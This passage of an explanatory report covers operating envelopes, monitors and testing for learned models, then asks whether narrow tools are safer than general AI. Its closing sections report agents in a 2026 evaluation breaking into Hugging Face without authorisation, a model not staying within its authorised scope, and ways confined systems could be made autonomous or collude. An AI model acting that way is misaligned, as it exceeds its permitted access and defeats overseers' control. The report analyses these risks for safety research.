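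Every practical method therefore rests on an assumption about what has changed. The simplest is that only the mix of inputs differs. The road detector's average accuracy in a second town is then its known accuracy in each condition, weighted by how common that condition is there, so estimating it requires no labelled images from that town. The calculation fails if a hidden factor has changed the accuracy within either condition.

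Garg and colleagues estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its confidence. On labelled data, they find the threshold that the model's confidence exceeds as often as the model is right. If the model is right on 90% of cases and its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 90% of cases, the threshold is 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on only 78% of cases at a new site, they estimate its accuracy there at 78%. In their experiments, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. It assumes that the relation between confidence and accuracy stays the same, but a model that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong. Li and colleagues' network was as confident on striped textures as on real ImageNet objects.

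Labelled cases from the new site remove the need for the assumption. For a model with an accuracy near 90%, 200 randomly chosen cases are enough to estimate its average accuracy there to within about 4 percentage points. In breast screening, these labels are slow to arrive because some missed cancers emerge only years later.

### Boundaries that people can't read

A hospital can check a condition such as "scans from these two machines" before it buys the model. With a feature-based boundary, it has to run its own scans through the model to learn how many would pass, and the result covers only those scans. A pilot who knows that fog is excluded can divert before reaching it, but a monitor that rejects an image because 512 internal numbers lie too far from a cluster gives no warning beforehand and doesn't show whether to clean the lens, wait or hand over to someone else. Retraining the network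 also moves the boundary, because the features change, so a regulator can't compare two versions of the boundary by reading them.

The kernel envelope is easier to inspect because its axes are named quantities, so an engineer can look up any altitude and speed and see which recorded flights support it. But nobody can picture a region made of 622,110 kernels, or notice that something is missing by reading through them.

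Some methods explain each rejection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) gives the example of a badly written 5 that a network read as a 0. The detector flagged it and displayed the closest training examples of the predicted digit and of other digits. The input looked like the 5s and quite different from the 0s, so a person could see the mistake. This works for a digit that anyone can recognise, but it would help less with a scan that the human reader also finds ambiguous. The students who described groups of misclassified photographs also show how easily people draw the wrong lesson from examples.

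*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) tries to make the internal check meaningful by identifying the internal features that a landing model relies on for its prediction, and discarding the prediction when those features are absent from an image. An engineer can then say which evidence was missing, even if the image meets every declared condition and the model gives a confident answer. The paper calls images that lack these features "out of model scope", but Guérin and colleagues define scope differently, because an image can contain all the right features and the model can still put the runway in the wrong place.

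## What can a declared envelope be relied on for?

A human-readable envelope may still be useful when it doesn't match the region where the model works, though the mismatch matters far more for some uses than for others. People use envelopes to rule out conditions where the model does badly, record what its makers tested, settle who is responsible for a failure, and predict whether the model will get the next input right.

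### Ruling out, recording, assigning and predicting

Excluding a condition works well when failures are concentrated in something that users can name and notice in time. Night is the clearest example, since detectors trained on clear daytime images lost 50% to 63% of their score after dark. Excluding night driving therefore prevents many errors, even if the list of exclusions is incomplete. Fog is harder to exclude because Taylor and colleagues couldn't reliably recognise it from the camera. Excluding some conditions also doesn't show that a model works in the remaining ones. The runway detector, for example, was wrong on about a fifth of the images inside its landing cone.

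A declared envelope usually has too little detail to serve as a record of testing. Recht and colleagues built three sets of photographs that fitted the same description, and average accuracy differed by 14 points between them. To know what a published score refers to, a buyer also needs to know how the testers chose the inputs, how common each kind was and which version of the model they ran. A record with those details stays true because the test has already taken place, but after the next software update the product may no longer be the one that was tested.

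Responsibility doesn't depend on the model's competence. When the power failed in San Francisco, every condition that Waymo had declared still held, so the company had no grounds to claim that its cars were outside their limits. A regulator can hold a maker responsible for everything inside the envelope, including failures that nobody foresaw. Dividing responsibility this way is fair only if users can tell where the boundary is. For example, no driver can judge ASAM's threshold for heavy rain through a windscreen, so a maker could use that condition to shift blame to the driver without making the car any safer.

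Because of the mismatch, a declared envelope can't be relied on to predict whether the model will be right on the next input. The runway detector was right on 80.4% of the images inside the cone and 77.6% of those outside, so knowing which side an image was on was almost no help in deciding whether to trust the answer. At best, an envelope supports a claim about a rate, such as "wrong on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs of this kind, in this mix".

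### Stating how common each condition is

Most envelopes don't state how often each condition is expected. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in a passage reprinted in Safe Autonomy's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, ask developers to state this and to identify conditions that are rare but still in scope, such as toll booths and police traffic stops. If an envelope doesn't mention toll booths, a tester can't tell whether the car has to handle them. When toll booths are listed as rare, the tester knows that a random sample of driving will contain too few of them, so they need a separate test.

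Their list covers much more than weather and a map. A circle around the centre of Pittsburgh could include Canton Avenue, a very steep, partly cobbled street where cars slide downhill in winter. The list also covers the delay and availability of communications, including those with people. Waymo's cars stopped in the blackout because of a similar condition, the time remote workers took to reply.

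*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) assigns a probability to every cell of the envelope because, as with the detector in two towns, overall accuracy depends on how often each kind of input occurs. A classifier that is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs can score 94% or 86% depending on the tester's mix of the two, and would score 90.7% with Germany's mix.

Nobody could write down a probability for every cell when there are many attributes, as in the earlier example with twelve attributes of three levels each. Wiesbrock's method needs only how common each value is on its own, which takes 36 numbers in this example, and simple rules for attributes that affect each other, such as fewer pedestrians on rainy days. A program then computes a full set of cell probabilities that fits these inputs.

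Drawing test cases from these probabilities lets developers calculate when to stop testing. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 inputs and the developers expect half that rate. They accept a 5% chance of passing a system that is exactly at the limit and a 20% chance of failing one that is as good as they expect. Wiesbrock's formula then gives about 20,000 test cases. A test that requires 3,000 trials without a failure is shorter, but a system with the expected rate of one failure in 2,000 inputs would have a 78% chance of failing it.

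An average over the mix can still hide a high error rate in one group. In another example, a train's detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the detector misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit has to hold for each group separately.

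The method is still vulnerable to hidden factors. Developers are supposed to keep splitting cells until the failure rate is likely to be the same within each one, but Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible with realistic resources. He argues that a rough model of the mix is better than none, and cites earlier experiments in which even rough models gave better tests than covering combinations evenly.

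### Starting from the harm

A developer who starts from a list of conditions has to guess which ones matter. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, start from hazards instead. For a car that parks itself, they take a hazard such as failing to detect an obstacle and trace its possible causes back to measurable conditions, such as lighting in lux or visibility in metres. Each condition is then listed because it could contribute to a hazard.

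The list can still be incomplete, because engineers can trace only the causes they think of. The published attributes include rain, fog, snow, lighting and speed, but not how much of a pedestrian is hidden from view. That attribute recurred in the weak groups that Gannamaneni and colleagues found in real detectors.

Setting the limits is also difficult. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine them by fitting decision trees (series of yes-or-no questions) to simulation records. In their published example, two rules contradict each other. For the same lighting, visibility and sun angle, one excludes every speed above 43.79 km/h, and the other allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if rain stays below a limit. An engineer can at least find such a mistake by reading the rules, which isn't possible with a boundary in a network's features.

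ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of road vehicles, is also organised around hazards. It covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera and a correctly running program miss a pedestrian. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers can deal with known hazardous situations by changing the system or restricting its envelope. They have to look for unknown ones by testing widely until they have grounds to believe few remain.

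The same categories fit other learned models. Collapsed lungs without a chest drain were an unknown hazardous situation until Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the problem by looking through the network's mistakes. An envelope can't deliberately exclude a situation that nobody has found yet. Knowing about a situation isn't enough either, as the floods in San Francisco showed.

Testers can estimate how common unknown failures are without knowing what they are. If 3,000 fresh inputs produce no new kind of failure, testers can be 95% confident that new kinds occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs. This holds only if the sample has the same mix of inputs that the system will receive in use.

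### Counting use outside the envelope

A failure rate from testing says nothing about how often people will use the model outside its envelope. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, add this to the calculation. Let p be the failure rate inside the envelope and q the share of use that falls outside it. Nobody can test everything outside in a representative way, so they assume that the model always fails there:

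overall failure rate ≤ p × (1 − q) + q

Kläs and colleagues use the example of a stop-sign detector for public roads in Germany, which may miss at most 0.2% of signs without a warning. Some cars will cross into France, and Germany may redesign its signs. If q is 0.05%, tests have to show a failure rate of at most 0.15%. The table adds more terms one at a time, using the paper's illustrative figures.

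| Term added to the calculation | Highest failure rate that tests may show |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the envelope | 0.15% |
| A runtime check catches at least 30% of failures | 0.21% |
| A GPS check catches 49.5% of use outside the envelope | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The GPS check counts in the calculation because engineers can estimate how often it works. Kläs and colleagues also recommend more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but give them no credit. Developers have no representative sample of inputs from outside the envelope, so they can't justify an estimate of how many such a detector would catch. A simple condition that people can check is therefore more useful in a safety argument than a learned boundary.

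The weak point is p, which holds only for the mix of conditions in the test sample. A hard winter that covers more signs with snow could push the failure rate past the limit even if every car stays in Germany.

An uncertainty wrapper, developed by some of the same researchers, makes this separation for each input while the model is in use, without using the model's internals. One part estimates the chance that the input is outside the envelope, for example from the car's location. Another estimates the chance of an error under the current conditions, such as rain or a dirty lens. It uses a decision tree to sort inputs into groups, each with an upper limit on its error rate, measured on separate data. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* had already distinguished these two sources of uncertainty in 2018, along with a third, the model's own limitations.

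Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, tested a decision-tree wrapper on about 400,000 simulated pedestrian detections, with weather based on ten years of observations. The tree's estimates had an average squared error of 0.122, compared with 0.203 for always predicting the average error rate. The recorded conditions therefore explained about 40% of the variation in whether the detector was right, far more than the landing cone explained for the runway detector. The tree was also almost never overconfident. Smoother alternatives, meant to avoid a jump in the estimate when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away, were overconfident more often.

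The simulator made this easier, because it recorded each pedestrian's distance and how much of them was hidden. A real car has no distance measurement for a pedestrian it has failed to detect. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies the method to numerical medical data and models with much lower error rates, where better input records may be available.

### Testing at each new site

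There is little direct evidence that local testing catches failures. The one good case is the trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 NHS sites, after which researchers had to reset its threshold.

A site test can detect this kind of shift long before it can show that the detector works. Based on figures from the Swiss study of three mammography machines, a shared threshold would flag about 23% of mammograms on the Siemens machine and 5% on the Philips one, or about 115 against 25 in a trial run of 500 mammograms. Staff could notice the difference without waiting to learn which women had cancer, although a different group of patients could also cause it. Measuring how many cancers the detector finds on the new machine takes about 6,000 mammograms and perhaps years of follow-up.

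Short trials also miss rare conditions. If a storm floods the streets on one day a year, a two-week trial has about a 4% chance of including it. Waymo writes that it validates its system before driving without a human in any new area, but the blackout and the floods both stopped its cars in a city where it was already operating.

### How people use a description of a model's limits

Someone who works alongside a model has to decide when to overrule it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn a model's error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. Workers on Mechanical Turk played a game in which a program called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could also ask for the right answer, which earned nothing. If Marvin is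 right with probability p, accepting pays off only when

4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, or p > 80%

Players improved with practice, but slowly. One player's Marvin failed on every small circle. The player learned to overrule it first on small red circles and later on small blue ones, and made most of the wrong decisions before round 45. Scores were higher when the errors followed one rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed two. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased.

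Each condition had only 25 players, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam. That may also have removed people who tried but never learned the boundary, so the results could overstate how well people learn.

Knowing the boundary helps a player much less when Marvin's accuracy is similar on both sides of it. If Marvin is right on 80% of objects and always wrong on the rest, a player who knows which are which earns 3.2 cents a round. If Marvin were instead like the runway detector, right on 80.4% of objects inside a known boundary and 77.6% outside it, a player who knew the boundary perfectly would earn less than a tenth of a cent a round.

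Seven years later, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still finds little research comparing how different patterns of errors affect people who work with AI.

Developers can also describe the boundary instead of leaving users to discover it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls accounts of how a model performs on particular groups "behavior descriptions". Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated writing them in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people had to describe the regions themselves. Only half did so accurately, and that half performed significantly better.

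The automated method looks for groups of inputs where people rely on the model too much or too little, and a language model describes each group in words, such as "uncongested highways at night". In a short course, users then try an example from each group, find out whether they and the model were right, and read the group's description with advice to use or ignore the model.

The main test was spotting traffic lights in blurred road photographs. People alone were right 72% of the time, and the model 78%. The course raised the accuracy of people working with the model by 5.2%. On multiple-choice questions with answers from GPT-3.5, the course had no effect, and showing the advice without it made people less accurate. Mozannar and colleagues had deliberately included subjects on which GPT-3.5 was unusually strong or weak, so there were differences to learn.

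Users of the traffic-light model also received a card with its accuracy in several conditions:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| More than five traffic lights | 90% |
| One to four traffic lights | 62% |
| No traffic lights | 86% |
| No cars | 83% |
| Few pedestrians | 76% |
| Daytime or overcast weather | 75% |

The number of traffic lights matters most, but a user who knew it wouldn't need the model. Results under the conditions a user could check independently are all within 5 points of the 78% average.

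### Margins and monitoring

A safety engineer could object that no component has a perfectly known envelope. Nobody knows the exact load at which a particular bolt will break, so engineers load it well below the estimate and inspect it regularly. On this view, learned models need only the same treatment.

A margin works for a bolt because the risk of breaking falls steadily as the load falls. Some learned models have a quantity that tracks error in the same way on average. For example, chemists can usually get more accurate predictions by accepting only compounds close to the training data. But the LiDAR detectors did better in heavier snow, and the runway detector was wrong almost as often inside its cone as outside. Three monitors together rejected 41% of the runway images, and the error rate on the rest was still 17.7%.

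*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows what aviation would require, using the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Failures with minor effects may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Once engineers divide this allowance among the system's parts, the learned sign detector is allowed 2 failures in 10,000. The runway detector's error rate per image was about 1,000 times as high, although some of its errors were only badly fitting boxes.

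The system uses 12 images of each sign and gives the alert if the detector finds the sign in enough of them, which makes up for errors on single images. If the detector misses the sign in 20% of images, independently each time, and four detections are enough, the system misses about 6 signs in 100,000, well within the allowance.

However, 12 images of one sign show the same dirt and much the same glare, so the misses aren't independent. Pai points out that a trained model's errors are systematic, because the same input always gets the same answer. If one sign in 1,000 has a hidden factor that makes the detector miss it in every image, the system misses at least 10 signs in 10,000, five times the allowance. Taking more images of each sign wouldn't help. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the allowance takes about 15,000 different signs without a miss, and extra images of the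 same signs don't count toward that total.

The engineers' objection is stronger when the model isn't the main protection. In Pai's example, the pilot is also watching for the sign, which is why a missed alert counts as minor. Kläs and colleagues suggest that a warning that often fails to appear can be better than none if people already accepted the risk without it. Ryan and McDermid also rely on backup when they propose checking whether another part of the system can cover each gap. A robotaxi has no driver to act as backup, so its maker has to build a backup that doesn't fail on the same inputs as the model.

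## Does uncertainty about competence weaken the safety case for narrow tools over general AI?

Nearly all the models whose limits researchers have tried to map are narrow, meaning each does one kind of task, such as finding runways or scoring mammograms. A general model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, handles many kinds without retraining. Some prominent researchers want developers to build powerful narrow tools instead of general systems that outperform people at nearly everything, partly because they consider narrow tools safer. The safety argument may be weaker than it sounds if even the makers of a narrow tool can't say exactly where it works.

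### What advocates of narrow tools propose

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that advanced AI can take the form of many separate services, such as translation or engineering design, rather than a single agent with goals of its own. Each service has a bounded purpose, a bounded set of actions and fixed resources. Development stays separate from use, so a translation program doesn't need to be able to build other AI systems. He writes that stable products built for a specific purpose also lend themselves to extensive testing before release.

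In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger lies in AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He calls powerful systems that lack this full combination Tool AI, and thinks society can govern their risks as it governs those of other powerful technologies. To keep the combination from being built, he would cap the computing power that goes into AI and hold makers strictly liable for systems with all three properties. He also warns, in the chapter *Engineering the future*, that a tool isn't automatically safe.

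Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning, is mainly worried about agents, systems that choose actions to pursue a goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) break agency down into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. They claim that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Developers can restrict an agent's intelligence by training it on limited data for one task, and its affordances by letting it only drive a car or run a drug-discovery robot. Bengio and colleagues think such narrow agents might be safe to operate, although several could collude.

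Their main proposal, Scientist AI, is general rather than narrow. It would answer questions on any subject with probabilities, but would have no goals and take no actions in the world.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI laboratories to agree on how smart their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. Such a cap would not limit how broad a system could be.

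| Proposal | What it restricts | Must the system's knowledge be narrow? |
|---|---|---|
| AI services | Task, actions and resources | No |
| Tool AI | Autonomy, generality and intelligence in combination | No, if autonomy or intelligence is limited |
| Narrow agents | Knowledge and actions | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Goals and actions | No |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Level of capability | No |

The case for narrow tools contains two claims that people often confuse. The reliability claim is that a narrow tool works dependably within known limits. The limited-harm claim is that a narrow tool can't do much damage even when it fails, because it can do so little. Drexler's point about testing supports the reliability claim, and Bengio and colleagues' restrictions on actions support the limited-harm claim.

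### The reliability claim

Drexler and Aguirre argue that people can test narrow tools and put numbers on their safety. Experiments by Wang and colleagues on Go, D'Amour and colleagues on retrained networks, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on X-rays show how much ordinary testing can miss. One could combine these premises to infer that the mismatch between envelopes and competence regions is a reason to doubt narrow tools, but none of these writers does so.

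Go programs show that a narrow system can be controllable without being reliable. Keep The Future Human gives AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players, as an example of a system that is "capable but narrow and very controllable". KataGo, a program of the same kind, lost nearly every game to a weak adversary that had found its blind spot. KataGo remained as easy to control as before, and the only harm was lost games, but it was not reliable on all legal positions. Aguirre accepts that superhuman narrow systems may have exploitable weaknesses "due to their narrowness", but still prefers them to general AI.

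He asks that any guarantee consist of a probability and a reason to believe it. Testers can supply the probability by running enough trials without a failure, but the reason to believe it covers only one mix of inputs and one version of the model. Drexler speaks of stable products, but he also wants developers to pool the experience of many deployed copies and send out upgrades, so that every self-driving car learns from millions of miles of driving. This is a sensible way to reduce errors, but each upgrade makes the old test results out of date.

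Aguirre also hopes for mathematical proof. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, such as that a person can always shut the program down, and he expects AI to help them prove more. Such a proof is valuable, but it doesn't show that the program will recognise a pedestrian, because nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian in an array of pixels. Drexler similarly observes that developers build translation systems without a formal definition of translation. Proof therefore supports the limited-harm claim more than the reliability claim.

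### The limited-harm claim

A simple bound shows why uncertainty about competence matters less for the limited-harm claim:

expected harm in a year ≤ number of uses × failure rate × largest harm from one failure

Hidden factors, shortcuts and retraining all make a tool's failure rate uncertain, but the largest harm from one failure depends on what the tool is connected to. For example, a network that only draws boxes on pictures of runways can't send an email, even when its boxes are wrong.

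A model can also be competent outside its declared envelope, which is a problem for Bengio and colleagues' argument for narrow agents because that argument relies on limited capabilities. This extra competence is usually harmless when the model can only output labels from a fixed list, as when a European sign detector can also read a Chinese stop sign. But a model that screens drug candidates for toxicity can also rank compounds by how poisonous they are. Keep The Future Human counts this among the main risks of Tool AI, since a tool could give one person abilities that once required a team of willing chemists. The harm comes from correct outputs, which users can act on even when the tool can't. Restricting the actions a tool can take is therefore a safer basis for claiming that it can do only limited harm than assuming that its competence is limited, though access to some tools also needs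 restricting.

The claim that narrow tools can do only limited harm is harder to defend for tools that control physical systems. Bengio and colleagues list autonomous driving among their examples of narrow agents. This is plausible as a claim about losing control of AI, because a car that misreads a street can still only drive. But suppose a fleet makes 10 million trips a year, and tests limit serious crashes to 1 in a million trips, with at most five people hurt in each. The bound is then 10 crashes and 50 people hurt a year. If a hidden factor makes the true rate 1 in 100,000, the bound rises to 100 crashes and 500 people. The bound on total harm grows in proportion to the failure rate, even though the most harm a single crash can do hasn't changed.

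Averages also don't show whether failures happen together. Every car in a fleet may run the same model, so a condition that makes one car fail can make hundreds fail on the same evening. In the San Francisco blackout, the cars mostly just stopped. If the shared fault had been a failure to detect some kind of obstacle, many cars could have crashed before anyone had time to take the fleet off the road.

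Driving is also a task where narrowness itself may cause errors. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that driving is not really a narrow task. Fairly small AI systems can drive fairly reliably, but he thinks driving as reliably as safety demands takes extensive knowledge of the real world. If he is right, the claim that narrow tools are reliable is weakest for driving, where safety depends most on reliability.

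Some limits, such as a speed governor or a missing network cable, work whether or not the model is accurate. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. This guardrail relies on a learned model with its own competence region, so it is subject to the same uncertainty about competence.

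### Why a general model might have the smaller gap

Supporters of general models can argue that many failures of narrow tools come from narrow training. Li and colleagues' image network, for example, never had to learn what separates dogs from cats, whereas training on a large and varied collection of images encourages a model to learn the difference.

Drexler favors bounded AI services but argues that they can need broad knowledge. Translation is a bounded task, yet doing it well can require knowledge of sport, law, chemistry and human motives. He describes a Google system that handled 12 language pairs with no more parameters than a single-pair system, at close to the same quality. Sentences with the same meaning clustered together inside the system, whatever their language, so it seemed to represent meaning independently of language. Drexler concludes that limiting a system's task doesn't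 require limiting its knowledge, and he expects the same to hold for driving.

Results from 2025 and 2026 support part of this. *Scaling Pretrained Representations* (2026) found that large pretrained models provided a better basis for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the pretrained chemistry model performed well across the PFAS compounds in its benchmark. But broad pretraining helped only with some kinds of change. It did not help with rare property values in Antoniuk and colleagues' tests, and detectors using general image features failed to flag most dishes that a food classifier had never seen. High scores on the rebuilt image benchmarks are also weak evidence, since the newest models may have trained on those photographs.

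These studies mostly cover models that are broad within one kind of data, and they don't directly compare a general system with a narrow tool on the same job. A company can also combine breadth and focus. Aguirre suggests in Keep The Future Human that developers could use half their computing power for general training and half for training on one narrow range of tasks, which would give a specialist skill backed by general intelligence. Developers already make smaller, specialised models out of larger general ones.

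Building narrow tools from one general model creates a safety risk that separately built tools don't share. If a hospital's scan reader, a bank's fraud detector and a car's camera system are all built from the same model, a weakness in that model could appear in all three. Testing each tool by itself would not reveal how often they fail at the same time.

### Models that report their own uncertainty

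A general model could also be safer if it warned its users when it was likely to be wrong. Bengio and colleagues design Scientist AI around this idea. Ordinary training produces one model that fits the data, even when other models would fit equally well. Scientist AI would instead weigh every theory that fits the data and average their predictions.

Scientist AI would handle the problem D'Amour and colleagues describe differently from a network trained in the ordinary way. Suppose two measurements that have always agreed now disagree. One theory relies on the first measurement and predicts that an action is safe, while another relies on the second and predicts harm. An ordinary network could confidently follow either theory, depending on its random starting values. If the two theories are equally simple, Scientist AI would put the probability of harm at 50%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit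 would block the action.

However, the weighting favors simpler theories. Each extra bit (binary digit) needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. If the theory that predicts harm fits the data as well as its rival but takes ten more bits, it gets 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. The estimated probability of harm is then about 0.1%, and the guardrail lets the action through. A hidden factor often adds this kind of length, because a theory that includes it must describe both the ordinary rule and the exception. Data that reveal the factor would correct the weights, but no such data exist until the factor appears.

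Proofs by Vovk and by Barber and colleagues show that no useful method can guarantee its accuracy on every single input without assumptions. The proposal doesn't contradict them, because it assumes that simpler theories are more likely. Its probabilities are only as good as that assumption and the language used to write the theories. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language is an important question. They also write that researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on specialised subjects with short theories, using networks much smaller than today's largest models.

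The confidence scores of Li and colleagues' language model rarely flagged examples from unfamiliar datasets. Narrow models have the same fault, as the confidence scores for drug molecules in ruined binding sites showed. On this evidence, neither general nor narrow models can yet be trusted to flag their own errors.

### What general models lack

Advocates of narrow tools can reply that a poor envelope is better than none. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that without a defined operating envelope, evaluating the risk of general models is "intractable" because they have too many possible applications. She compares them with aircraft, where authorities certify a particular design against specific requirements and no procedure exists for certifying a generic vehicle for every use.

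Her remedy is to extend operational design domains (ODDs) from driving to AI in general. An ODD of this kind has five categories:

- the application, such as law, finance or human health;
- the people involved, from end users to those who label the data;
- the vector, meaning the part of the system where a hazard arises, such as its training data or its interface;
- protected characteristics, such as race, age or disability;
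- the assets at stake.

Assessors list the hazards in each combination. In one of her examples, a skin-cancer classifier whose training data underrepresent some groups is more likely to miss cancers on darker skin. Each intended use needs its own assessment, so a company that sold one model for both health care and law would need two.

The familiar difficulty is the number of combinations. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 applications, 8 kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which makes 18,088 combinations before counting the vectors. Her categories also mostly describe where people use a system and who could be hurt, rather than what makes an input hard for the model. They would help a hospital ask whether a model is worse for some patients, but they wouldn't prompt it to check the effects of software upgrades or chest drains. Khlaaf leaves it to other research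 to estimate how likely each hazard is, noting that a learned model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. Her proposal would therefore give general models a declared envelope with the same gap between declared and actual competence that narrow tools have.

General models also have uneven strengths that users find hard to predict. In *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*, Das reports that Bengio said in February 2026 that it is becoming meaningless to talk of AI reaching human level, because systems will be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands". Das also cites an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during a competition. The model that Repantis and colleagues tested was wrong far more often on long chains of look-ups than on short ones. People may not learn such patterns easily even with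 training, since Mozannar and colleagues' course made no difference to people who used GPT-3.5's answers. Unevenness would also complicate OpenAI's proposed limits, because a single measure of a system's intelligence could miss a skill that makes it dangerous.

Events in 2026 strengthened the reply. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

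The danger in these cases is that highly capable agents used their ability to break into a company without authorisation, whereas a missed pedestrian is a failure of competence. A runway detector couldn't break into a company, however inaccurate its bounding boxes were.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that a physical firewall or ordinary safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which he calls a drill that a person at OpenAI launched. He is arguing against alarm, but his argument also supports the view that restricting a system's actions matters more than restricting its knowledge. It doesn't show that such restrictions will hold against more capable agents.

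### Evidence that would change the comparison

The best design may be a model with broad knowledge and few permitted actions. An invented example shows what the choice depends on. A narrow tool gives a harmful answer in 1% of uses, and each one costs 1 unit. A general model does so in only 0.2% of uses, but it also has a chance p, in each use, of acting outside its task at a cost of 10,000 units:

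expected cost of the narrow tool = 0.01

expected cost of the general model = 0.002 + 10,000 × p

The general model and the narrow tool are equally safe when p is 8 in 10 million. Showing with 95% confidence that p is lower would take about 3.7 million uses without an incident, and those uses would have to resemble future ones. If the general model can only return an answer in the same format as the narrow tool and has no other connection to the world, p should be close to zero and the general model is about five times as safe.

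The main dispute is whether developers can keep a general model confined like this. Drexler expects that restricting resources and information at a system's boundaries will limit what it can do. Aguirre warns in Keep The Future Human that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could make even Scientist AI autonomous by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and having other software carry out the answers.

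Records of confined general models in ordinary use would be more informative than further benchmark scores. The case for tools that know little outside their task would be stronger if agents kept getting around limits that engineers had set up properly, and weaker if incidents happened only where somebody had left a connection open.

Researchers could test the reliability claim by comparing the error rates of narrow and general models on shifted data. For example, they could give a mammogram detector and a general model the same images from a machine that neither had trained on. Telling an error rate of 5% from one of 10% takes roughly 430 labelled images per model. That is practical for common errors, but missed cancers are rare enough to need far larger samples. If general models consistently made fewer errors across many such tests, there would be much less reason to prefer narrow tools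 for work like driving, where the harm depends on the failure rate.

The same test could check self-reported uncertainty. If a general model used at hospitals it had never encountered were right on about 90% of the cases where it reported 90% confidence, staff could pass the doubtful cases to a radiologist. If it were right on only 70% of the cases where it reported 90% confidence, it would be more dangerous than a model that reported no confidence, because staff would have a reason to trust it.
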